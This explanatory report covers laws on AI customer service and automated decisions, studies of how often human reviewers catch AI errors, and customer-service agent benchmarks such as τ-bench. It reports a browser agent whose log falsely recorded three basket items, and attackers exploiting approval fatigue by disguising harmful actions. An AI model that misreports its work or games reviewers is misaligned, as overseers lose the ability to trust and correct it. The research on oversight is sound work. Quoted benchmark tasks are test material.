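Most of the binding rules on letting AI send messages concern disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a shop that builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is a provider. If the shop buys a finished chatbot, the vendor is normally the provider, but the shop can become one by modifying the system, for example with new training data, and running it under its own name. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

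Providers need not tell users that they are dealing with AI when this is obvious, but El Español's *Etiquetar la IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants companies to read that exception narrowly. It covers a coding assistant for software developers but not a customer service chatbot whose answers could pass for a person's. Neither a clause in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assistant" is sufficient notice. Users must be told by the first interaction at the latest, and AI agents must also say on whose behalf they act. Many companies still need to change their chatbots, since two in three of the Dutch ones in research cited by Welingelichte Kringen have human names.

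The duty under this part of Article 50 depends on whether the AI sends messages or only drafts them. If a representative reads a draft and sends it, the customer is corresponding with a person, so the duty probably doesn't apply. That may be true even if the representative changes nothing. A European customer who gets an unedited draft, as many of Alibaba's customers did, might never learn that an AI wrote it.

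Telling a customer that she is talking to an AI doesn't give her a way to reach a person. Other laws address access to a person, but unevenly. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that EU consumers have no general right covering all sectors to demand human contact when a business puts them through to a chatbot. The planned Digital Fairness Act might create one.

Under Article 12 of the EU's Digital Services Act, intermediaries such as social media platforms and online marketplaces must let users choose a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. A shop that sells only its own goods is not an intermediary, so this rule does not apply to it. It must give customers a telephone number and an email address before they buy online, as Welingelichte Kringen explains, but an AI could answer both. In *Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder*, the consumer association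 Consumentenbond reports that it found no telephone number for 23 of 100 companies.

Spain has gone further. Its customer service law, Ley 10/2025, requires large companies to answer calls within three minutes and prohibits them from relying only on automated systems, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Parliament passed it in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt, so they should have to comply from the end of 2026.

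American rules are narrower. California's AB 578 requires food delivery platforms to provide access to a person when automation fails. A proposed national rule would require companies to disclose that they are using automation and to transfer customers to a person on request. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) also lists related bills in states including Maine, Utah, Nevada and Illinois.

Since 19 June 2026, under EU Directive 2023/2673, consumers who buy financial products online have had a right to human intervention if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The right applies before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. A Croatian who buys health insurance from Triglav's AI over WhatsApp could presumably insist on speaking to a person, although more specific insurance rules may take precedence. The right is mainly about getting an explanation, and it doesn't stop an AI from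 deciding whether to insure the customer.

### What the law requires when an AI decides

The broadest rule on decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a $3,000 insurance claim very probably qualifies, because it decides whether the insurer will pay what it may owe under a contract. It is less clear whether refusing someone $180 for a coffee machine qualifies.

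A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it, or if the customer explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the customer can demand that a person intervene, and she can give her own view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data. A company that can use one of these exceptions doesn't need a person to approve each decision beforehand, but it does need someone to reconsider the case when the customer asks.

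Article 22 applies to approvals as well as refusals, because automatically paying a claim is also a decision with legal effects. In practice only refused customers have a reason to object, so the right mostly works as a form of appeal.

A Court of Justice ruling in December 2023 made it harder for an insurer to avoid Article 22 by having a representative confirm each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan. A lender that received information from SCHUFA had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, each company could say the other was responsible,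 and nobody would owe the customer the protections of Article 22.

SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, so the ruling doesn't directly settle what happens when an insurer's own AI advises its own staff. But the same reasoning would apply fairly easily. If representatives follow the AI's recommendation to refuse in 99 cases out of 100, the insurer will struggle to show that they are making the decisions. European data-protection authorities wrote in their 2018 guidelines that, for human involvement to be more than a token gesture, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The review times and rejection rates that IMDA recommends tracking would help an insurer check this.

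The customer can also demand an explanation. In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, and that providing a formula was not enough.

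In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22. At present an insurer that relies on the contract exception has to show that automating the decision is necessary, which is difficult if its own staff could make the same decision. Under the proposal, the staff's ability to make the decision would no longer count against the insurer. Customers would keep their right to human intervention afterwards. The change has no effect unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, so a company should check that they have done so before relying on it.

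The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a stronger right from 20 November 2026. If a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, they can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review both it and the decision. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms may remove posts automatically, but they may not decide users' complaints about removed posts or suspended accounts by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise those decisions.

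The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, a company no longer needs to rely on a short list of exceptions to automate most significant decisions. But it must tell the customer about the decision and let her comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. The Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click of approval doesn't make it a human decision there either.

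Only some American state laws draw the line exactly where supporters of this position want it, letting software approve requests but leaving refusals to people. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on those grounds. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical question can do so. The law places no similar limit on approvals. Because it covers delays and modifications, an insurer also can't get around the ban on refusals by having software leave a request unanswered or approve payment for only half the treatment.

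Other states have followed with different wording. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial on grounds of medical necessity, which arguably lets them rely heavily on it as long as somebody adds a reason. Texas forbids automated systems to make such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, comes closest of the three to describing what the reviewer has to do. It requires a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

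These laws have limits even in health care. They concern medical necessity, so insurers can generally still automate refusals based on lapsed cover. State insurance law also doesn't apply to the health plans that many large American employers fund themselves.

Applied to the cases in this account, the rules come out as follows.

| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A representative in the EU sends an AI's draft about the coffee machine | Probably nothing extra, since a person is already writing to the customer |
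| An AI tells an EU customer where her parcel is | Disclose that it is an AI |
| A user of an EU marketplace wants to contact the company | Offer a means of contact that isn't purely automated |
| An AI refuses the $3,000 claim in the EU | Have a person decide, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, have a person reconsider on request |
| An AI refuses the $3,000 claim in the UK | Inform the customer and have a person reconsider on request |
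| An AI in California finds an operation medically unnecessary | Have a licensed clinician decide |
| An AI in California refuses to refund the coffee machine | Honour any refund the law or the contract requires, but no person need decide |

The last row describes most retail refusals in the United States. The shop still owes the customer whatever its returns policy and consumer law require, but she may have to find a lawyer or go to a small claims court before a person reviews her case. Most American states also have no equivalent of SB 1120 for home insurance, so the household with the damaged floor has less protection from an automatic refusal than a California patient whose insurer doubts that she needs an operation.

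## Do people catch the errors in what they approve?

California's rule that only a clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. The same is true of a representative who approves drafts, refunds or claim denials. Several experiments have measured reviewers' catch rate, the share of errors they notice.

### Why people stop checking

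Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, even when contrary evidence is at hand. It can lead a representative to act on a bad suggestion, such as refusing the $3,000 water damage claim because of a supposed slow leak when the plumber's invoice mentions a burst pipe. It can also lead her to overlook what the software left out, such as a second question at the end of a customer's email.

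People are poor judges of whether they would catch an automated system's error. In one experiment, every pilot who got a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but much of her argument applies to someone who reads hundreds of drafts a day. If a representative reads 400 drafts a day and 3% are wrong, that is 12 bad drafts a day. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, there are only two, and the representative has even less reason to read each draft carefully.

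Bainbridge also observed that people lose skills they no longer use. A representative who has written replies for years knows the odd exceptions in the returns policy, but someone hired to approve drafts may never learn them.

Her third point was that companies automate a task because the machine does it better or faster, and then ask a person to confirm that the machine is doing it properly. A representative can't read a 40-page claim file in the minute the AI took, so she can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Language models are very good at writing text that does.

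### What doctors missed

The experiment most like reviewing a queue of customer service drafts comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, which are listed in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One got a drug's name wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one didn't treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

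In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only one physician caught all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company that counts every edited draft as checked will therefore overestimate how well its staff are checking.

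Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

The physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies, so they may have been less careful than at work. But they had only 18 messages to get through, and more than one draft in five was faulty, a far higher share than most approvers would see. All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own reply.

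An earlier simulation suggests how an error can remain after editing. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer specialists in Boston answered invented patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The specialists judged that the unedited draft could cause severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) and death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. The model dates from 2023, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

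The findings about editing are more likely to still apply. The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, the AI drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the specialists' own replies, and the drafts were less likely than those replies to tell a patient to come in. Chen and colleagues suspect that the specialists adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards the first answer they see.

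The specialists also agreed with each other much more when they had drafts (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they didn't (0.10). A manager might welcome the consistency, but if a draft is wrong, several people may make the same mistake.

### Drafting tools in daily use

Clinicians who use these tools at work reject most of the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In those that reported how often clinicians used the drafts, the rate ranged from 12% to 35.8%. In one of these studies, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software there also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no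 answer, which gave staff more to read.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. For each reply, the clinician had to start from either the AI draft or a blank page. They chose the draft 58% of the time, but only a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft.

Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds reading before they began to reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They spent less time writing (74 seconds compared with 88), and the total time was almost the same. The drafts were about 50 words long, so the extra 19 seconds is enough to read one but probably not to check it against the patient's record.

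*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), a study of 10,679 replies at UC San Diego, also found no clear time saving. Access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time and 17.9% longer replies, but no significant change in the time spent replying. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply. If so, careful checking can use up all the time that drafting was meant to save.

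These clinicians look more sceptical than the physicians in the simulation, but people also reject drafts for reasons other than errors, such as a gushing tone. Rejecting a draft still protects the patient from any errors in it. If clinicians use 20% of drafts, faulty and sound alike, and miss two-thirds of the errors in those, about 13% of faulty drafts reach a patient uncorrected. If the drafts improve and clinicians use 80% but still miss two-thirds of the errors, the figure rises to 53%. Fewer drafts would be faulty by then, but each faulty one would be about four times as likely to reach a patient uncorrected.

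*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya where an AI had advised the staff. The AI made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases. Clinicians kept about 42% of those recommendations out of the final record, but the other 67 ended up in it. In 118 encounters, which may overlap with those 115, a risk in the clinician's initial notes was gone by the end. The AI may therefore have helped as many patients as it endangered.

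### Customer service staff and people who supervise AI agents

The evidence on customer service staff is less direct. In Alibaba's trial of a drafting tool, Ni and colleagues checked whether the AI's diagnosis of the customer's problem matched the representative's. The weakest fifth of representatives adopted 40.4% of the suggestions that matched and 37.0% of those that didn't. The strongest fifth adopted 19.7% and 15.5%. A mismatch doesn't prove the AI was wrong, but it should have made representatives hesitate, and it made little difference to how often they adopted suggestions. They took six to eight seconds on average to decide.

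*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) reports a similar result from a test of an email tool, in which participants were briefed on what each reply should contain. When they used AI without writing any instructions for it, only 50% of their replies followed the briefing, the lowest share in the study. The researchers suspect that these participants wanted to finish quickly, as a representative with a long queue might.

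Alibaba later let an AI agent talk to customers directly. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, the agent handled only standard requests, which made up less than 10% of chats. Representatives watched these chats, could step in at any time, and took over whenever an algorithm flagged a high risk of failure. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial with 647 workers and 680,676 chats, the system made service faster with no material change in quality. This is encouraging for systems that direct people's attention to the riskiest chats, but it doesn't show how many failures the representatives noticed without the algorithm's help.

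In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so an insurer can't find badly reviewed claims by asking its staff how sure they are. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although finding a defect also creates more work. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

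Microsoft researchers and a colleague found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) that people also trust an agent's own account of its work. In their study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. In one task, the agent's log recorded that it had put three items in a shopping basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two. A representative could likewise believe a log entry that wrongly records a $180 refund as paid, unless the screen also shows the payment system's record.

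*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation. People who see too many requests for approval stop reading them. The paper also says that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this, either by wearing reviewers down or by making a harmful action look harmless in the summary. A fraudster could try to wear down a shop's reviewers by sending dozens of trivial requests before an expensive one.

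### Refusals that doctors signed in bulk

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals prepared by software without reviewing the claims, according to ProPublica's March 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software, called PXDX, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took about ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

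Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. It also said PXDX is simple code-matching software that doesn't use AI.

ProPublica did not establish how many of the refusals were wrong, so the case doesn't show what share of the errors the doctors caught. But nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have caught any error that required reading it. This is true whether or not the software counts as AI. The treatment had already taken place, but that does not help a patient who now has to pay for it.

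Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that such rules can make things worse, because the promise of human review makes a flawed system seem acceptable and an agency adopts software it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it.

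Green wrote about governments, but an insurer can reassure a regulator in the same way by saying that a person reviews every refusal. His argument is strongest when reviewers catch almost no errors. If they catch a third of wrongful refusals, requiring review still spares many households a loss, as long as the insurer doesn't use it as an excuse to run worse software.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish examines who takes the blame when review fails. She looks at accidents such as the crash of Air France flight 447 and argues that responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By default, UC San Diego's drafting tool added a line to the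 reply saying that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" it. The line disclosed to patients that AI was involved, but it also put the doctor's name to a review that may have taken seconds.

A company could protect its staff from unfair blame by recording how many cases each representative had each day and how much time its targets allowed for each case. An investigator could then see whether careful review was possible.

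### What might help reviewers catch more

Human review can work well under the right conditions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcripts are unusually easy to check because they can be compared with what the speaker said. According to the review, omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A representative approving a refund can check it against the order total, but has nothing to check against when a phone call is missing from the record.

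A shop could at least measure its staff's catch rate by planting errors in its refund queue, provided the software stops those errors from reaching customers. If staff catch 20 of 40 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 35% and 65%. Narrowing the margin to ten points either way takes about 100 planted errors.

Planted errors might also make people more careful, but the evidence is weak. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice could explain some or all of that rise, since no group went without the feedback. Alertness may also fade quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a failure that the automatic checks had exposed, participants fixed 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small,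 but they suggest that an occasional test error won't keep people alert all day.

The AI could highlight the parts of a draft that are most likely to be wrong, but the closest test of this idea gives it little support. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

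Marks could also draw reviewers' attention away from the unmarked text. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors in drafts without marks. With marks, they catch 80% of the errors inside marked passages and 20% of those outside. If the marks cover 70% of errors, the overall catch rate rises to 62%. If they cover only 30%, it falls to 38%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company should test the marks before relying on them.

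**Required reasons.** Some experiments have found that people show less automation bias when they know they will have to account for their accuracy, which gives some support for making approvers write down why they agree. But people can also give reasons for accepting a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants who accepted one often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". A better form would ask for something the representative can get only from the file, such as which document shows that the pipe leaked slowly, though this is useless if the AI fills in the answer for her.

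**Having representatives make their own judgement before they see the AI's** addresses anchoring directly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. This is the best-supported of the remedies, but representatives save little time if they must judge every case first. The extra time is easy to justify when refusing a $3,000 claim but hard to justify for parcel updates.

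*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond a certain point, sending more actions to a reviewer makes a system less safe because each one uses up some of her attention. For example, if an AI takes 500 actions a day and ten are harmful, a reviewer who sees all 500 might catch one of the ten. If software sends her only the 50 most suspicious actions, and six of those are harmful, she might catch three.

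Microsoft made a similar proposal in the US consultation, asking that only higher-impact or uncertain actions go to a person. The approach depends on picking the right cases, but reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale like the one for the cancer specialists). If the 50 suspicious actions included only one of the ten harmful ones, the reviewer would do better with the full queue. Bainbridge's argument also implies that representatives who see only difficult cases may lose the practice that routine ones gave them.

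### What catch rate to assume

The catch rate varies greatly with what people are checking and how much time they have.

| What people checked | Share of errors they caught |
|---|---|
| AI replies to patients, in a simulation | About 33% |
| Harmful AI recommendations in Kenyan clinics | About 42% |
| Hidden defects in an AI agent's code, before feedback | 28% |
| Hidden defects in an AI agent's code, after feedback | 51% |
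| Speech-recognition notes | Almost 90% |

A company that hasn't measured how many errors its approvers catch should probably assume they catch between a third and a half of those in plausible text. For refusals signed in bulk, it should assume they catch close to none. In the earlier invented example, reviewers caught half of the AI's errors. If they caught only a third, the approval limit for refunds would rise from $100 to about $150.

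Customer service staff could catch more errors than the doctors did, because a returns policy is simpler than medicine and software can show the order, the policy and the draft side by side. But staff usually have less training than doctors and less personal liability for a mistake, and they may review hundreds of drafts a day instead of 18. Current models also make fewer obvious mistakes than those in the older studies, so the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

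The clinical results probably apply best to refused claims and to questions about allergens or safety. In those cases, as with the child whose symptoms looked like a stomach bug, the approver has to notice that a fluent, sensible-looking answer has missed something. The results apply least well to refund amounts, which software can check against the order before a representative sees them.

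## How reliable are systems that act alone?

If an AI rarely makes errors, approvers who miss half of them do little harm. The error rate matters even more when an AI agent is allowed to send replies and resolve cases without prior approval, because every mistake takes effect. Researchers mostly estimate this rate with simulated customers, since few companies would let an untested agent handle real refunds.

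### A shop that exists only in software

Researchers at Sierra, a company that builds AI customer service agents for other businesses, created the best-known of these tests, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, a written policy, and tools that let an AI agent read or change the database. The shop's tools can, for example, cancel an order or return an item.

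A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent sees only the customer's messages. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result, which the researchers worked out in advance, and searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed. The agent passes only if both are right, so it fails if it issues the wrong refund, however pleasant the conversation was.

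In one of the 115 shop tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to check who she is, look up the order and the current prices, tell her that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, get her agreement, and process the return.

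An agent might act too early and exchange the chair as soon as she mentions it, which uses up the one change the order allows. It might misread her and assume that she cares more about the two exchanges than the one return. It might also break policy by returning the bottle without asking her to confirm. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their program would miss this last kind of mistake, because the database still ends up correct.

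### How the agents went wrong

GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, acted too early in a similar task. A customer wrote that he wanted "a couple of exchanges", for a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The policy required the agent to collect every item before using the exchange tool, because the tool works only once per order. The agent exchanged the keyboard, then tried to exchange the thermostat and got an error. It escalated the case, but it had already used the order's only exchange.

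The agent had asked the customer to confirm each exchange, and he said yes both times. He didn't know about the rule, so asking him to confirm didn't protect him. A company that relies on customers to approve an agent's actions will have the same problem whenever a customer doesn't know the policy.

In another task, a customer asked for a less bright desk lamp, preferably one that plugs into the wall. The shop had exactly one suitable lamp, but the agent misread her request and failed to pick it from the stock list. She accepted the agent's recommendation without checking it.

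The airline tasks are a harder test of whether the agent follows policy. Customers with the cheapest tickets can't change their flights, but the booking tool doesn't enforce this, so the agent has to apply the rule itself. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In the shop, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so GPT-4o seems to have needed the policy much less there. A company with unusual rules should therefore expect more errors than one with ordinary rules, and has more reason to build the rules into its tools.

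Yao and colleagues also read 36 of GPT-4o's failures in the shop. In 55% of them, the agent got a detail wrong, such as by choosing the wrong lamp, or gave the customer wrong information. In 25% it took the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it dealt with only part of a longer request. For example, one customer asked it to correct her address on all her orders, and it stopped after checking one.

### Succeeding eight times in a row

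A single success doesn't show that an agent will succeed at the same task again. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

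| Success per attempt | Both of 2 | All of 4 | All of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times and count the successes, c. They then divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row is 15/28, or about 54%.

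The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent, which is rarely true. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts in the shop. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row about 2% of the time. The actual figure was just under 25%, because it solved some tasks nearly every time and hardly ever solved others.

One agent might fail at random on 10% of its attempts at every task, while another handles nine kinds of request perfectly and always fails at a tenth. Both succeed 90% of the time, but pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task eight times in a row, is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. A manager can identify the kind of request the second agent fails at and give it to representatives, but can't do that with the first, which may fail at any kind. Correcting one mistake also does less to prevent the next when the agent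 errs at random, which weakens the argument that an AI's mistakes are easier to fix than a human team's.

A customer with a broken coffee machine needs the agent to succeed only once, so the relevant measure for her is the success rate per attempt. But if her neighbour reports the same fault on the same day, the agent might give them different answers.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this inconsistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in its output. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task has a consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four attempts out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half.

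Princeton's leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents by how consistently they perform on airline tasks without known faults. The agent with the highest overall consistency score (0.77) succeeded in 83.1% of attempts. An agent that succeeded in 32.1% of attempts scored 0.69, higher than one that succeeded in 80.8% (0.65), because failing at the same tasks every time also counts as consistent. A company should look at both the success rate and the consistency score.

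Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability, though it improved moderately on the customer service tasks. Many models also remained sensitive to the phrasing of instructions. If so, a shop that rewords its prompt should test the agent again, even when the rules stay the same.

More encouragingly, the researchers found that recent models' estimates of their own accuracy matched their results more closely, and that on the customer service tasks most had also become better at telling their successes from their failures. This supports escalating cases when the AI is unsure. However, the researchers asked each agent how confident it was only after it had finished, when a real refund would already have gone out. An insurer that wants to escalate claims based on confidence would have to test the estimates its agent gives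 before acting.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When Yao and colleagues published their test, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35.2% at the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 passed 20.0% and 10.8%. These scores are now out of date, as is the conclusion that even the best models fail more than half the time.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a phone company test in which the agent has to use its own tools and also guide customers through steps on their own devices. The models tested did markedly worse than when the agent could do everything itself. But LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, scores so close to the maximum that the test can no longer show which of the leading models is more reliable.

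Sierra's researchers then made the knowledge harder to find. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures. An average task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten tool calls, and the agent can discover some tools only by reading about them in a document. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze her card. To pass, the agent must cancel the card instead, because of the bank's policies and her transaction history.

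In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of attempts at the bank. No set-up completed more than 13.4% of tasks on all four attempts. Even when the researchers gave the agent the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, has since scored Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Its table is undated but includes models released as late as September 2026. If its set-up is comparable, the best score roughly doubled within the year, but the leading agent still failed almost half the time.

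Phone calls are harder for AI agents than chat. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement explains that if an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it can't verify the customer, and everything after that fails. Voice agents have improved quickly, though. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, their best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents.

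| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, by text | 35.2%, GPT-4o, 2024 (Yao and colleagues) | 83.1%, the most consistent agent, on corrected tasks, 2026 (Princeton's leaderboard) |
| Phone company, by text | No figure | 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 (LLM Stats) |
| Bank, by text | 25.5%, GPT-5.2, March 2026 (Shi and colleagues) | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max, autumn 2026 (Artificial Analysis) |
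| Shared tasks, by voice | 30%, gpt-realtime-1.0, August 2025 (Sierra) | 67%, grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, April 2026 (Sierra) |

The table suggests that a shop with a short, sensible returns policy can expect far fewer errors than an insurer whose rules are spread over hundreds of documents. The insurer can't assume that a model that scores 99% on the phone company test will decide 99% of its claims correctly.

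### Wrong answer keys and patient customers

Some of the agents' failures were caused by mistakes in the test. Outside auditors found faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, accuracy rose significantly for all the agents. Sierra has since corrected its airline, shop and phone company tasks, with help from Amazon and from Anthropic, whose models are evaluated on the test.

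Scores can also be too high. In December 2025, Princeton researchers removed one agent's results from their *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's worked examples had included test tasks. Keeping test tasks private makes this less likely. Artificial Analysis added a private set for automated business workflows to its index in September 2026.

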